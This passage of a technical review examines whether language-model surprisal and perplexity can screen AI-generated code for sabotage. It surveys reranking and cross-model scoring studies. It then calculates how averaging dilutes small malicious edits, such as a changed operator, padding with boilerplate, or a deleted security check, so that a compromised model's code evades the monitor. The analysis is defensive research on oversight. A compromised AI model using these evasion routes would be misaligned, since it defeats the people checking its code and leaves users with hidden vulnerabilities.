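Yang, Kolak and colleagues argue that even a perfect language model could not identify correct code by its predictability. Training rewards a model for imitating existing code, which contains bugs. Correctness also depends on what the developer intended and how the program behaves in tests, and much of that information is missing from the code.

Ranking programs by average surprisal per token may place a subtly wrong program spread over several readable lines above a correct but dense one. Suppose the correct version is a single line of 12 tokens with a total surprisal of 12 nats, while the wrong version has 40 tokens and a total of 16 nats. The averages are 1.0 and 0.4 nats per token, so the wrong version ranks higher, even though the model assigns the correct version a total probability about 55 times as high.

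Ray and colleagues found a real bug in a predictable line. A programmer had copied a statement about `maxChunkSize` and forgotten to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. The copied statement had low surprisal because it appeared elsewhere, and correcting it raised the line's surprisal by 5.75 bits per token. They also found a new logging statement that had high surprisal but no bug.

None of these studies tested deliberate tampering. In the cases the cache model caught, a programmer had accidentally departed from the file's usual pattern, but a saboteur could write a bug that follows it.

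### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer models often reproduce programmers' mistakes. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) gave models the code leading up to a line where a programmer had introduced a bug. The models wrote the correct line and the buggy line about equally often, in an average ratio of 1.01 to 1.00.

In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) compared what models write with how they score existing code. They used 16,899 pairs of buggy and fixed Java statements and tested models including StarCoder2, Mellum and SmolLM3. Each model scored both versions of a statement given the same preceding code. They also searched a large collection of training code for both versions and found neither for 67% of the pairs.

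When the models wrote the line themselves, they produced the buggy version far more often than the fixed one. But when the researchers compared the two versions by either their least or most probable token, the fixed version scored better, whichever version had been in the training data. The Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly the probabilities are spread, favoured the buggy version when only that version had been in the training data.

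The two results are compatible because a model writes one token at a time, so a buggy line can begin with the more likely token and contain a very unlikely one later. The choice of score therefore matters as well as the choice of model. Hardware limited the study to models of up to 20 billion parameters, so its results may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

Other recent work also favours local scores over averages, though for different tasks. *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) found that the perplexity of a whole snippet was an unstable predictor of how hard people found it to understand, and recommends examining surprisal at particular places in the code. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) trained small classifiers on signals from inside a model to locate faulty lines. The classifiers were useful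 only for programs already known to be wrong, and they learned from labelled errors, which a raw surprisal score does not use.

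## Does likelihood pick out the correct candidate?

Screening chooses between whole programs, and in most experiments on that choice, a model ranked its own samples. McDanel leaves out a model's score for its own candidate, but these experiments still show how closely likelihood follows correctness. They also show that the result depends heavily on how the score handles length.

### A model ranking its own samples

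*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten Python problems. The problems had an average of 7.7 unit tests each, and a program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem.

Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct functions, solved 37.7% of the problems with a single sample. When it wrote 100 samples per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems. Picking the sample with the highest mean log-probability solved 44.5%, a gain of only 6.8 percentage points over a single sample, compared with the 39.8 points a perfect selector would gain.

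With the 12-billion-parameter Codex without the extra training, ranking candidates by the mean again beat picking one at random, while ranking them by the sum could do slightly worse than random.

### Length bias

Candidates can be ranked by their mean surprisal per token or by the sum over all tokens, with lower values ranking higher. A candidate with 50 tokens that average 0.40 nats has a total of 20 nats, while one with 200 tokens that average 0.25 nats has a total of 50. Ranking by the sum puts the shorter candidate first, and ranking by the mean reverses the order.

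Ranking by total surprisal favours short programs, including ones that do nothing. Suppose the model gives a function containing only `pass`, Python's do-nothing statement, a total surprisal of 5 nats, which is a probability of about 0.7%. The 50-token candidate, at 20 nats, has a probability of about two in a billion. Even a model that nearly always writes correct code can produce these numbers, because there are many ways to write a correct program and very few ways to write an empty one. The model's probability of writing correct code is spread over all the correct versions, and a candidate's total surprisal measures the probability of only one of them.

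The average has the opposite weakness, because predictable padding improves it. It falls whenever the next token has a lower surprisal than the average so far. For example, a program might start with 20 tokens at 1 nat each and then repeat itself for 180 tokens at 0.02 nats each. Its total would be 23.6 nats and its average 0.118 nats per token, well below the 0.40 of the 50-token candidate.

In *Coder Reviewer Reranking for Code Generation*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) showed that both problems occur in practice. For each problem in MBPP, a collection of Python problems, they added three useless programs to a Codex model's samples. One contained only a return statement, one used a separate line of code to print each number from 1 to 50, and one contained only a comment repeating the request. Ranking by the total favoured the nearly empty programs, and ranking by the average favoured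 the repetitive one.

With real samples, accuracy declined under both rankings as the number of samples grew. A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct program, but also a useless one with an excellent score.

Simple filters can make the ranking more accurate. Zhang and colleagues removed empty programs, functions containing only `return` or `pass`, and programs that a standard compression tool could shrink to less than a quarter of their size. They also removed comments and printed messages. On HumanEval, these steps raised the accuracy of ranking by the total from 38.1% to 45.1%, but ranking by the average improved only from 59.7% to 60.2%.

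### Scoring the request given the program

A useless program is usually a poor guide to what the user asked for. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second score, for which the model takes the program first and assigns a probability to the request. With q for the request and c for the candidate, the combined score is

log P(c | q) + log P(q | c)

By Bayes' rule, log P(q | c) equals log P(c | q) + log P(q) − log P(c). The request is the same for every candidate, so log P(q) cannot affect the order, and the combined score ranks candidates by

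2 × log P(c | q) − log P(c)

The subtracted term lowers the score of programs that would be likely whatever the user had asked for. The equivalence is only approximate in practice, because the model computes the two probabilities from different prompts. But it shows a problem with McDanel's printed formula, which leaves out the request and so favors the programs that the subtracted term penalizes.

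The table gives the percentage of problems that Codex002, the strongest of the three Codex models tested, solved when each method chose from 25 samples. The researchers had first filtered out useless programs and programs that crashed. Spider is a collection of requests for database queries.

| Ranking | HumanEval | MBPP, cleaned version | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 49.2 | 58.8 | 65.2 |
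| Program given request, total | 45.1 | 59.8 | 74.1 |
| Program given request, average | 60.2 | 60.5 | 69.9 |
| Request given program | 61.2 | 59.5 | 67.5 |
| Both, totals | 56.7 | 64.4 | 74.5 |
| Both, averages | 62.5 | 61.6 | 71.0 |

The best combined score beat the best score based on the program alone in 43 of 48 model-dataset pairs. All five exceptions involved models from the CodeGen family. Scoring only the request favoured the program that merely repeated the request in a comment.

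The second score probably offers little protection against sabotage, because a program that does what the user asked and also opens a security hole still makes the request easy to predict.

The choice between total and average remains unsettled. The average was far better on HumanEval, but the total was better on Spider, both for Codex002 and for the largest models of the two other families. *Pragmatic Reasoning improves LLM Code Generation* (2025) uses totals on the grounds that dividing by length can introduce its own bias. Another option is to divide by something that grows more slowly than length. Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz (2026), in *Decaf*, divided the summed log-probability by

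((5 + number of tokens) / 6)^0.6

This divisor is 3.78 for the 50-token candidate and 8.32 for the 200-token candidate. It reduces their total surprisals from 20 and 50 nats to 5.29 and 6.01, so the shorter candidate still ranks first, but by a much smaller margin.

### Decompilers and circuit designs

Several studies from 2026 used likelihood as a baseline for choosing among samples. Two of them concern decompilation, which turns a compiled program back into readable source code. *Decaf* drew 32 candidates per function from a model with 22 billion parameters and compared three ways of choosing one. The first used length-adjusted log-probability, the second compiled each candidate and measured how much its bytes differed from the original program's, and the third used a model trained to judge whether two pieces of compiled code do the same thing.

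The table shows the percentage of functions that behaved correctly. "Real" and "Synth" are two parts of ExeBench, a collection of C functions. For Synth, a tool had reconstructed missing type definitions. The code was compiled either without optimisation (O0) or with it (O2).

| Functions | One sample | Log-probability | Byte difference | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, names removed, O0 | 68.1 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 87.3 |
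| Real, names removed, O2 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| Real, names kept, O0 | 61.3 | 71.2 | 83.5 | 86.5 |
| Real, names kept, O2 | 53.8 | 66.1 | 82.0 | 82.7 |
| Synth, names kept, O0 | 70.3 | 79.5 | 84.6 | 86.9 |
| Synth, names kept, O2 | 47.5 | 62.5 | 53.6 | 54.5 |

Choosing by log-probability beat taking a single sample in every row, by 3 to 15 points, and it was the best method in the last row. On the same functions with another decompiler, LLM4Decompile, it raised accuracy only from 22.0% to 25.8%, while the trained model reached 38.0%. The two stronger methods could also compare each candidate with the original program, which screening cannot do when a user asks for new code, because there is no original.

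Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Decompilation*, ranked 100 candidates per function by perplexity, considering only those that compiled. In three of four set-ups, perplexity was the best selection method that did not run the code. It raised accuracy from 68.2% for a random pick to 73.3% in one set-up, from 47.0% to 55.0% in another, and from 59.4% to 65.1% in the third. In the fourth, it scored 70.4% against 69.5% for a random pick, a difference within sampling error. Selecting candidates by how they behaved when run reached 86.3% on ExeBench.

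The same study suggests one reason the gains are so modest. Mächtle and colleagues gave the decompilers the correct code up to each point and checked whether they ranked the correct next token first. The decompilers did so for 88.5% of brackets and other structural tokens, but only 76.3% of names. Compiling a program discards many of its names, so the decompiler has to guess them. A wrong guess often doesn't change what the program does, but an unlikely name still raises the perplexity.

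Likelihood did worse on Verilog, a language for designing digital circuits. In *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) drew ten candidates per problem and picked the one with the highest mean log-probability. This solved 35.47% of the VerilogEval-v2 problems, which they compare with 53.99% for each model's single default answer. But the 53.99% covers nine models, including three commercial ones that gave no probabilities. For the six models with both results, the default answers solved 41.77%, so the loss was 6.3 percentage points rather than 18.5.

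All six models lost accuracy on VerilogEval-v2. On a second collection, ResBench, the average fell from 45.54% to 39.88%, although one model, HaVen, improved from 46.43% to 53.57%. Adding the probability of the request given the program did not help on average in either collection.

These results do not show that choosing by likelihood is worse than choosing at random. The default answers came from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, while the ten candidates came from random sampling. Random samples are often less accurate than the greedy answer, so sampling may explain part of the loss. Yang, Hu and colleagues attribute the poor result to the difference between Verilog and the languages that dominate training data. If they are right, likelihood works worst in languages that are rare in the scoring model's training data.

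### Scoring answers with a second model

A model that ranks its own samples is poorly suited to catching its confident mistakes, because it assigned those tokens a high probability when it generated them. A second model may not make the same mistake. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) reports the main test of this idea. In its example, Llama-3-8B wrongly answers "1942" when asked what year the United States entered the Second World War. Qwen2.5-7B, given the question and this answer, assigns "1942" a low probability.

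The study used seven models from five families, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. Each source model answered up to 2,000 questions per benchmark, and a reference model scored the answers in a single pass. The score was *cross-model perplexity*, the perplexity of the source model's answer under the reference model, given the question.

The four benchmarks were MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects; TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with a supporting passage; TriviaQA without the passage; and GSM8K, school mathematics problems that the models solved step by step. Across all 15 pairs of models on MMLU, cross-model perplexity detected wrong answers with a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the source model's own uncertainty.

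The next table compares more methods, using only pairs whose accuracies differed by more than 5 percentage points. All figures are mean AUROCs.

| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model's own entropy | 0.586 | 0.719 | 0.774 | 0.584 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
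| Asking the second model if the answer is right | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Comparing with the second model's own answer | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |

Cross-model perplexity did best on MMLU, where the answer is a single token. There it measures little more than how much probability the second model assigns to the same option, which explains why comparing the two models' answers works about equally well. GSM8K is a closer match for code because its answers can be up to 256 tokens long. On GSM8K, cross-model perplexity scored only 0.62, while having the second model solve the problem and comparing the results scored 0.90.

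Generating a second answer takes much more compute than one scoring pass. For code, comparing the two answers would also be harder, because two correct programs rarely have the same text, so a user would have to run both on the same inputs.

Asking the second model directly whether an answer was right worked barely better than guessing on three of the four benchmarks. *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) reports a similar result for Java code. Models of up to 4 billion parameters were no use as judges of correctness until trained on labelled examples. After training, their verdicts agreed moderately with test results (Cohen's kappa of 0.45 to 0.57, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4.1-mini, a larger commercial model, reached 0.54 without such training.

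### Cross-model entropy

The entropy in the table is a different quantity from average surprisal. At each position, it measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all possible tokens:

entropy = −Σ P(v) × ln P(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

*Cross-model entropy* is the average of this quantity over the positions in the answer, computed from the second model's probabilities. The value at each position depends on the question and the preceding tokens, but not on which token comes next in the answer.

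Suppose a reference model assigns `<` a probability of 0.98 and `<=` a probability of 0.02 in a loop comparison. The entropy at that position is only 0.098 nats, but if the candidate contains `<=`, the surprisal is 3.91 nats. If the model instead assigns equal probability to ten variable names, the entropy and the surprisal of each name are both 2.30 nats. High entropy therefore means that the model spreads probability across several tokens, while high surprisal with low entropy means that it puts most of the probability on a different token from the one in the candidate. A small malicious edit would more likely produce the second pattern, which cross-model entropy would miss.

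Gorbett and Jana warn that cross-model perplexity can penalise a correct answer just because the second model would have phrased it differently. Cross-model entropy is less sensitive to wording, which is partly why it did better on TriviaQA when the questions came with a passage. A correct program can also be written in many ways.

### Long answers and evenly matched models

Gorbett and Jana also grouped cases by which of the two models was wrong. When only the source model was wrong, average cross-model perplexity was nine times as high as in the other cases for one pair of models on MMLU, and 18 times as high for a pair on TriviaQA. On GSM8K, it was only three times as high. Perplexity grows exponentially with surprisal, so a few extreme answers may account for much of the two larger increases in the average.

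A plausible reason for the weaker effect on long answers is that one mistake makes the next steps predictable. If a solution states that 7 × 8 is 54, the second model may give "54" a low probability, but it computes every later probability with 54 already in the text, so steps that follow correctly from the wrong number get ordinary probabilities. When the researchers scored only the final number, it was almost as useful as scoring the whole solution. A program has no equivalent final answer among its tokens.

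The worst result came from Qwen2.5-7B scoring Mistral-7B's answers on TriviaQA with a passage. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 65% and 64%, and the AUROC was 0.42, so wrong answers tended to look slightly less suspicious than correct ones. Gorbett and Jana suggest that the second model shared the first one's gaps in knowledge. Shared gaps may not fully explain the result, because cross-model entropy still had an AUROC of 0.77 for the same pair. Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC was also below chance, at 0.47, on answers from OLMo-7B, which was 13 percentage points less accurate than Qwen2.5-7B. Differences in phrasing could have contributed to both results.

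On MMLU, some of the best results came from pairs of models of similar size but different families, so a large difference in ability was not necessary. This supports McDanel's preference for diverse judges. Accuracy gaps mattered more on TriviaQA with a passage, where pairs with large gaps averaged 0.78, compared with 0.59 for pairs with small gaps.

The study leaves code generation to future work. Its AUROC also compares answers to different questions, which is slightly different from ranking candidates for the same request. A score can do well on AUROC partly because it tracks question difficulty, which doesn't help in choosing between programs written for the same request.

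In every pair tested, the second model was at least as accurate as the source model. In practice, screening would often use weaker open models to score code from the leading commercial ones. Gorbett and Jana did not test a weaker second model directly, but they expect the signal to degrade as the second model loses its advantage.

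## How averaging hides a small edit

A change to a few tokens affects average surprisal less as the program gets longer, which is why McDanel assumed a relatively large edit.

### The dilution formula

Suppose an honest program has n tokens and an average surprisal of a, so its total is n × a. An edit replaces k of the tokens, and each replacement has D nats more surprisal than the token it replaced. If nothing else changes, the total becomes n × a + kD, and the average rises by

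rise in average surprisal = kD/n

The perplexity is multiplied by exp(kD/n). *Dilution* is the shrinking of this effect as n grows.

In a hypothetical example, an honest program has 400 tokens with an average surprisal of 0.30 nats, or 120 nats in total. An edit changes five tokens and adds 4 nats to each, meaning the reference model assigns each new token about 1/55 of the old one's probability. The total rises to 140 nats, the average to 0.35, and the perplexity from 1.35 to 1.42.

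Many serious bugs are smaller than that. Changing `<` to `<=` in a loop can make a program read past the end of an array. If the reference model gave the original operator a probability of 90% and the new one 10%, then D is ln(0.90/0.10), or 2.20 nats. Averaged over 400 tokens, that adds 0.0055 nats per token and raises the perplexity from 1.350 to 1.357. Even replacing a near-certain token with a one-in-a-million token would add only 13.8 nats to the total and raise the perplexity to 1.40.

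Adding more judges does not solve the problem. Each judge's average divides by the same n, so averaging over the judges only replaces D with its mean across them.

### Honest candidates also differ

Whether a rise of 0.05 nats is noticeable depends on how much honest candidates for the same request vary. A simple model of their variance has two parts:

variance of the average = t² + s²/n

Here s is the standard deviation of the surprisal of individual tokens, or *token noise*. If the tokens are independent, this noise averages out in longer programs. The term t covers differences in style and approach that affect the whole program, such as a preference for one library over another, and that remain however long the program is.

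Take s = 1 and t² = 0.0075, again as illustrative values. At 400 tokens, s²/n is 0.0025, so the variance is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.1 nats. The five-token edit raises the average by 0.05 nats, or half a standard deviation. In general,

separation = (kD/n) / √(t² + s²/n)

If the averages of honest and edited programs both follow bell curves with this spread, the AUROC is Φ(separation/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The √2 is there because both programs' averages vary. At 400 tokens, the AUROC is Φ(0.354), or 0.64.

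The table repeats the calculation for other lengths. The last column shows the result if honest candidates had no differences in style.

| Tokens | Rise in average | Standard deviation | Separation | AUROC | AUROC with t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.500 | 0.180 | 2.77 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 4,000 | 0.005 | 0.088 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

Without style differences, the separation is kD/(s√n), which falls as 1/√n, so a program ten times as long has a separation about a third as large. With style differences, the noise stops shrinking once s²/n is small compared with t², and the separation approaches kD/(tn), which falls as 1/n. The terms s²/n and t² are equal when n = s²/t², which is 133 tokens with these values.

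The AUROC drops below 0.9 at about 77 tokens, the length of a short function. At 400 tokens, a cut-off that flags 1% of unedited programs would catch only about 3% of the edited ones. For the single changed operator, the AUROC is 0.59 at 40 tokens and 0.52 at 400.

### When the edited candidate still wins

A ranking does not need a cut-off, because it only has to place some honest candidate ahead of the edited one. Suppose that without the edit, the compromised model's candidate would have come first, with an average surprisal lower than the runner-up's by a lead L. The edited version still wins if

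kD/n < L

A 400-token program that leads by more than 0.05 nats stays ahead after the five-token edit, and one that leads by more than 0.0055 nats stays ahead after the operator change.

In the same bell-curve model, each of five equally good candidates has a 20% chance of ranking first. If one of them contains the five-token edit, its chance falls to about 0.1% when the programs are 40 tokens long, 10% at 400 tokens and 19% at 4,000. Compared with picking a candidate at random, the ranking therefore blocks nearly all such edits at 40 tokens, half at 400 and almost none at 4,000.

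### Measured surprisal of code tokens

Cooper and Scholak (2024), in *Perplexed*, provide figures that can replace the assumed value of s. They ran SantaCoder, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 49,325 Python files and recorded the surprisal of tokens in function calls. These are some of their results for calls to code outside the project, in nats:

| Token | Count | Mean | Standard deviation |
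|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the call | 297,963 | 0.322 | 1.142 |
| Opening bracket | 675,737 | 0.912 | 1.869 |
| Variable or other name used as an argument | 473,886 | 0.195 | 0.691 |
| String | 912,211 | 1.139 | 2.111 |

Weighted by their counts, the twelve token types for these calls have a combined mean of about 0.77 nats and a standard deviation of about 1.7. With s = 1.7 and the other inputs unchanged, the AUROC for the five-token edit would be 0.89 at 40 tokens, 0.61 at 400 and 0.52 at 4,000. The data cover only function calls, and Cooper and Scholak left out common built-in functions such as `print`, so the figure for whole programs could differ.

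A standard deviation twice the mean suggests that a few very surprising tokens account for much of the total. *Hot or Cold?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in 40 Python samples scored by a model with two billion parameters. The token surprisals had a skewness of 3.31, compared with 0 for a symmetrical distribution. The perplexity was 1.61 (an average of 0.48 nats per token), compared with 4.73 for English descriptions of the same code.

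Zhu and colleagues also report a standard deviation of 0.24 for code, which is far below the figures from *Perplexed* and may refer to losses on a different scale. Using 0.24 would raise the AUROC at 400 tokens only from 0.64 to 0.66, because most of the variance at that length already comes from t. The skew matters more for short programs, since the average of 40 skewed values may not follow a bell curve.

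Surprisal is also uneven within a program. Zhu and colleagues ranked every token against the others in its snippet. The first token of a line was, on average, harder to predict than about 70% of the tokens, and the first token of an indented block was harder than 80% to 83%. At these points the programmer decides what to do next, and the grammar then limits what can follow.

*EARL* (Shi and Gao, 2025) measured a model's entropy as it wrote more than 210,000 tokens of Verilog. Entropy was below 0.15 for over 80% of the tokens and above 0.6 for only a small minority. The model was nearly certain about module headers, port lists and white space, and least certain about conditions, timing triggers and operations on data. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025) reports a similar imbalance in three open models working on financial questions and code, where about 90% of predictions gave a single token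 a probability of at least one half.

A model's entropy while writing code is only an indirect guide to the surprisal a second model would assign. Still, the Verilog result suggests D may often be smaller than the examples above assume, because many security bugs involve a condition, where models' predictions tend to be uncertain. If a reference model gives the original token a probability of 40% and the replacement 30%, D is only 0.29 nats, and the average surprisal of a 400-token program rises by 0.0007 nats.

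### How much style adds

The value of t is harder to estimate, because it should come from honest candidates written for the same request. *Between Lines of Code* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 10,000 human-written Python functions with versions that CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote from the same descriptions. Under CodeLlama, average surprisal was 0.83 nats per token for the machine's code and 1.66 for the human code. The gap of 0.83 nats is about 17 times the effect of the five-token edit. It was largest for white space (1.61 nats) and comments (1.53), and was 0.42 for names.

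CodeLlama was scoring its own output there, so two machine-written candidates should differ much less under a third model. The study's figures give a rough upper limit on the spread between candidates. On functions from the same collection, CodeLlama's average log-probability separated its own code from human code with an AUROC of 0.885. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, that AUROC and a gap of 0.83 nats would imply a standard deviation of about 0.49 nats. This includes differences between easy and hard requests, which don't affect a ranking for a single request. If the spread between candidates were that large, the AUROC for the five-token edit at 400 tokens would be 0.53.

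The choice of language or framework can also change the average. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) had two models write seven GPU operations in six programming languages and frameworks. For all seven operations, both models had higher average entropy when writing in TVM IR than in the more widely known CUDA. If a request doesn't specify a language or framework, two honest candidates may have different averages for this reason alone, regardless of their length.

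### Averages over long texts

Researchers have also encountered dilution when using perplexity to evaluate how well models handle long documents. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that models' perplexity on a collection of government reports had almost no correlation with their scores on LongBench, a set of tasks with long documents. When they recalculated perplexity using only the tokens that were much easier to predict with the whole document than with just the text immediately before them, the correlation became −0.96, meaning that models with lower perplexity tended to score higher. Fewer than 10% of the tokens in the reports depended this strongly on distant text.

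A later count, in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026), used a longer stretch of nearby text and found even fewer. Only 1.42% of the tokens evaluated from the same collection qualified, or about 466 per document of nearly 33,000 tokens. If each of them were one nat harder to predict, the document's average surprisal would rise by only 0.014 nats. These studies compare models on the same text, whereas screening compares texts under the same models, but the arithmetic is the same.

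*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a model that copies strings of zeros and ones. If the model confidently copies every initial stretch of some endless string, then for every long enough stretch there is another string of the same length that the model copies wrongly, and the two have almost the same average surprisal. The paper's experiments compared a string of zeros with one that differed only in its last digit. As the strings grew longer, their average surprisals converged, both for a small model trained on copying and, with more noise, for Google's Gemma 3 4B.

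The proof relies both on averaging, which dilutes the effect of the edit, and on the model's predictions for the two strings becoming nearly identical. Veličković and colleagues attribute their result mainly to the averaging. The result applies to a common type of language model, but it doesn't specify how long a program must be for the result to hold.

Averaging works much better when the signal is spread over the whole text, as it is with machine authorship. If every token carries an extra δ nats, the average rises by δ at any length, while the noise in the average shrinks as the text gets longer. In tests by Shi and colleagues on snippets of at most 128 tokens, the average log-probability under the source model identified machine-written code with a mean AUROC of 0.76 across 24 combinations of model and data.

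*Are AI Coders Snitches?* (2025) tested whether perplexity could show that a piece of code had been in a model's training data. Perplexity's AUROC improved from 0.536 to 0.615 as the average length rose from 150 to 250. But the AUROC of another score fell from 0.635 to 0.588 between average lengths of 250 and 350.

Concentrating on a few selected tokens can also give worse results than ordinary perplexity. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tried two versions of the measure that Fang and colleagues proposed on fairly short reasoning texts. The two versions had correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. The paper suggests that a correction for long documents helped little on texts of that length.

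### Boilerplate, missing checks and knock-on effects

The dilution formula assumes that an edit replaces some tokens and leaves the surprisal of the rest unchanged. Real candidates also differ in how much predictable boilerplate they contain. Adding 100 tokens of boilerplate at 0.05 nats each to the 400-token program lowers its average from 0.30 to 0.25 nats, as much as the five-token edit raises it.

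Some boilerplate is easy to recognise, such as the licence notices, copyright statements, version tags and author names that Kotti and colleagues removed from the tops of files before scoring them. Boilerplate inside the code is harder to separate out. *Invisible Entropy* (2025) lists underscores, dots, colons, brackets, spaces and newlines among the tokens that most often have low entropy, and these occur throughout a program. But they are not always predictable. In the SantaCoder data, opening brackets had a higher average surprisal than the names in the calls.

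Length may lower the average even without boilerplate. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that with more preceding text, models could predict a growing share of tokens with near certainty, and the average entropy fell. It is unclear whether code behaves the same way. Kotti and colleagues found no reliable link between file size and perplexity across 14 programming languages, but the correlation was −0.42, and a test on so few languages could easily have missed a real effect.

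A missing security check is a harder case, because the omitted code has no tokens to score. If an edit deletes m tokens with an average surprisal of b, the average changes by

m(a − b)/(n − m)

Suppose a check takes up 12 tokens at 0.80 nats each. Removing it from the 400-token program changes the average by 12 × (0.30 − 0.80)/388, or −0.015 nats, so the program looks slightly more natural without the check. In most programs, this would happen whenever the deleted code was harder to predict than the rest, even if it was not unusual.

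Omitting the check can still raise the surprisal of the next statement, which appears where the reference model predicted the check. If the first token of that statement has a probability of 50% after the check but only 15% without it, its surprisal rises by 1.2 nats, much less than the 9.6 nats removed with the check. The increase is also hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, since the first token of a line is often surprising anyway.

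An edit can also change the surprisal of tokens that come after it, so the numerator of the dilution formula has to include those changes as well as the surprisal of the edited tokens. Suppose one odd token adds 4 nats to a 400-token program. If each of the next 30 tokens becomes 0.1 nats harder to predict, the total rises by 7 nats and the average by 0.0175. If each becomes 0.1 nats easier to predict, the total rises by 1 nat and the average by 0.0025.

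When Cooper and Scholak grouped tokens by their place in the program's structure, nearly all of the ten worst-predicted groups came from code with syntax errors. This may be because an error makes the code after it harder to predict, or because broken code is rare in training data. *Study of Distractors in Neural Models of Code* (2023) found that individual operators and names could change a model's prediction probability by at least 10%. This evidence is indirect, because the study's tasks, which included finding misused variables, did not measure next-token surprisal.

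A mistake can also make later mistakes more likely under the model. Kotti and colleagues cite Ding and colleagues (2023), who evaluated 100,000 function completions and found that errors in the prompt often carried over into the code the models wrote. If a reference model behaves the same way, a wrong name will be surprising the first time it appears and much less so when it appears again.

### Why adding does not help

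Ranking candidates of equal length by total surprisal always gives the same order as ranking them by the average, so it doesn't make a small edit easier to detect. The five-token edit adds 20 nats to the total whatever the program's length, but the differences between unedited programs are no longer divided by length either. At 400 tokens, a standard deviation of 0.1 nats in the average becomes 40 nats in the total. The edit is still half a standard deviation, so the AUROC is still 0.64.

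When the lengths differ, the total's bias towards short programs can outweigh the effect of the edit. Each ordinary token adds 0.30 nats in this example, so 67 extra tokens add about as much as the edit does. An unedited 500-token program has a total of 150 nats and ranks below the edited 400-token program, which has 140. Averaging would rank the two correctly, because the unedited program has a mean of 0.30 nats per token and the edited one has 0.35.

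Suppose the lengths of honest candidates average 400 tokens with a standard deviation of 100. Variation in length then contributes a standard deviation of 30 nats to the total score, which raises the overall standard deviation from 40 to 50 nats and lowers the AUROC to 0.61. A total also rewards leaving out the security check more than an average does, because deleting the check's 12 tokens removes most of their 9.6 nats from the score.

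## Scoring lines, deletions and probability ratios instead of the average

Dilution comes from dividing by the length of the whole program, so scoring single tokens or lines reduces it. But scores for small pieces of benign code vary more than scores for whole programs, and a long program has so many pieces that some can look suspicious by chance.

### The most surprising token

The simplest alternative ranks each candidate by its most surprising token. Length does not dilute this score, but the edit affects it only if no unedited token is more surprising. Suppose 2% of unedited tokens are at least as surprising as the edited one. A 400-token program then has about eight such tokens, and the chance that it has none is 0.98^400, or 0.03%.

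Let F be the chance that a program contains no honest token as surprising as the edit. If an honest and an edited program have the same length and their tokens are independent, the edited one has the higher maximum in two cases. With probability F, the honest program has nothing to match the edit. With probability (1 − F)², both programs contain honest tokens that exceed the edit, and the edited program wins half the time by luck. Adding F and (1 − F)²/2 gives

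AUROC = (1 + F²)/2

With the 2% figure, this is 0.60 at 40 tokens and 0.50 at 400. For it to reach 0.9 at 400 tokens, only about one honest token in 3,600 could be as surprising as the edit. A bizarre token might be surprising enough, but a comparison operator with a probability of 10% would not be.

The maximum also penalises length, because an 800-token program has twice as many chances to contain an odd token as a 400-token one, so it suits short pieces of code better. When Al-Kaswan and colleagues compared buggy and fixed versions of a Java statement, scoring by the least probable token favoured the fixed version, but a single statement has few other tokens that could be less probable than the faulty one.

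### Surprisal minus entropy

Many of the honest tokens that spoil the maximum are freely chosen names. The reference model's entropy at a position is the surprisal it expects there, so subtracting it corrects for the free choice:

excess surprisal = surprisal of the actual token − entropy at that position

If the token really came from the reference model's own probabilities, the excess would average zero. The table shows four invented cases.

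| Token | Surprisal | Entropy | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 50 equally likely names | 3.91 | 3.91 | 0.00 |
| Operator at 10%, with the other 90% on one alternative | 2.30 | 0.33 | 1.98 |
| Condition at 30%, with alternatives at 40% and 30% | 1.20 | 1.09 | 0.12 |
| Token at 0.5%, with 99% on one alternative | 5.30 | 0.06 | 5.24 |

Plain surprisal ranks the harmless name above the changed operator, and the subtraction reverses their order. But when the reference model spreads its probability over many possible conditions, a wrong condition has almost no excess, as in the third row. The last row could equally be a correct token, since a loop that needs `<=` also gets a high excess whenever the model gives `<` a high probability.

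Averaging the excess over the program would still dilute the edit's effect. If the subtraction halved both the token noise and the differences in style without changing that effect, the AUROC for the five-token edit would rise from 0.64 to 0.76 at 400 tokens, but only from 0.52 to 0.53 at 4,000. Calculating the excess also requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position, so in practice the user has to run the reference model on their own hardware.

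### Fixed windows

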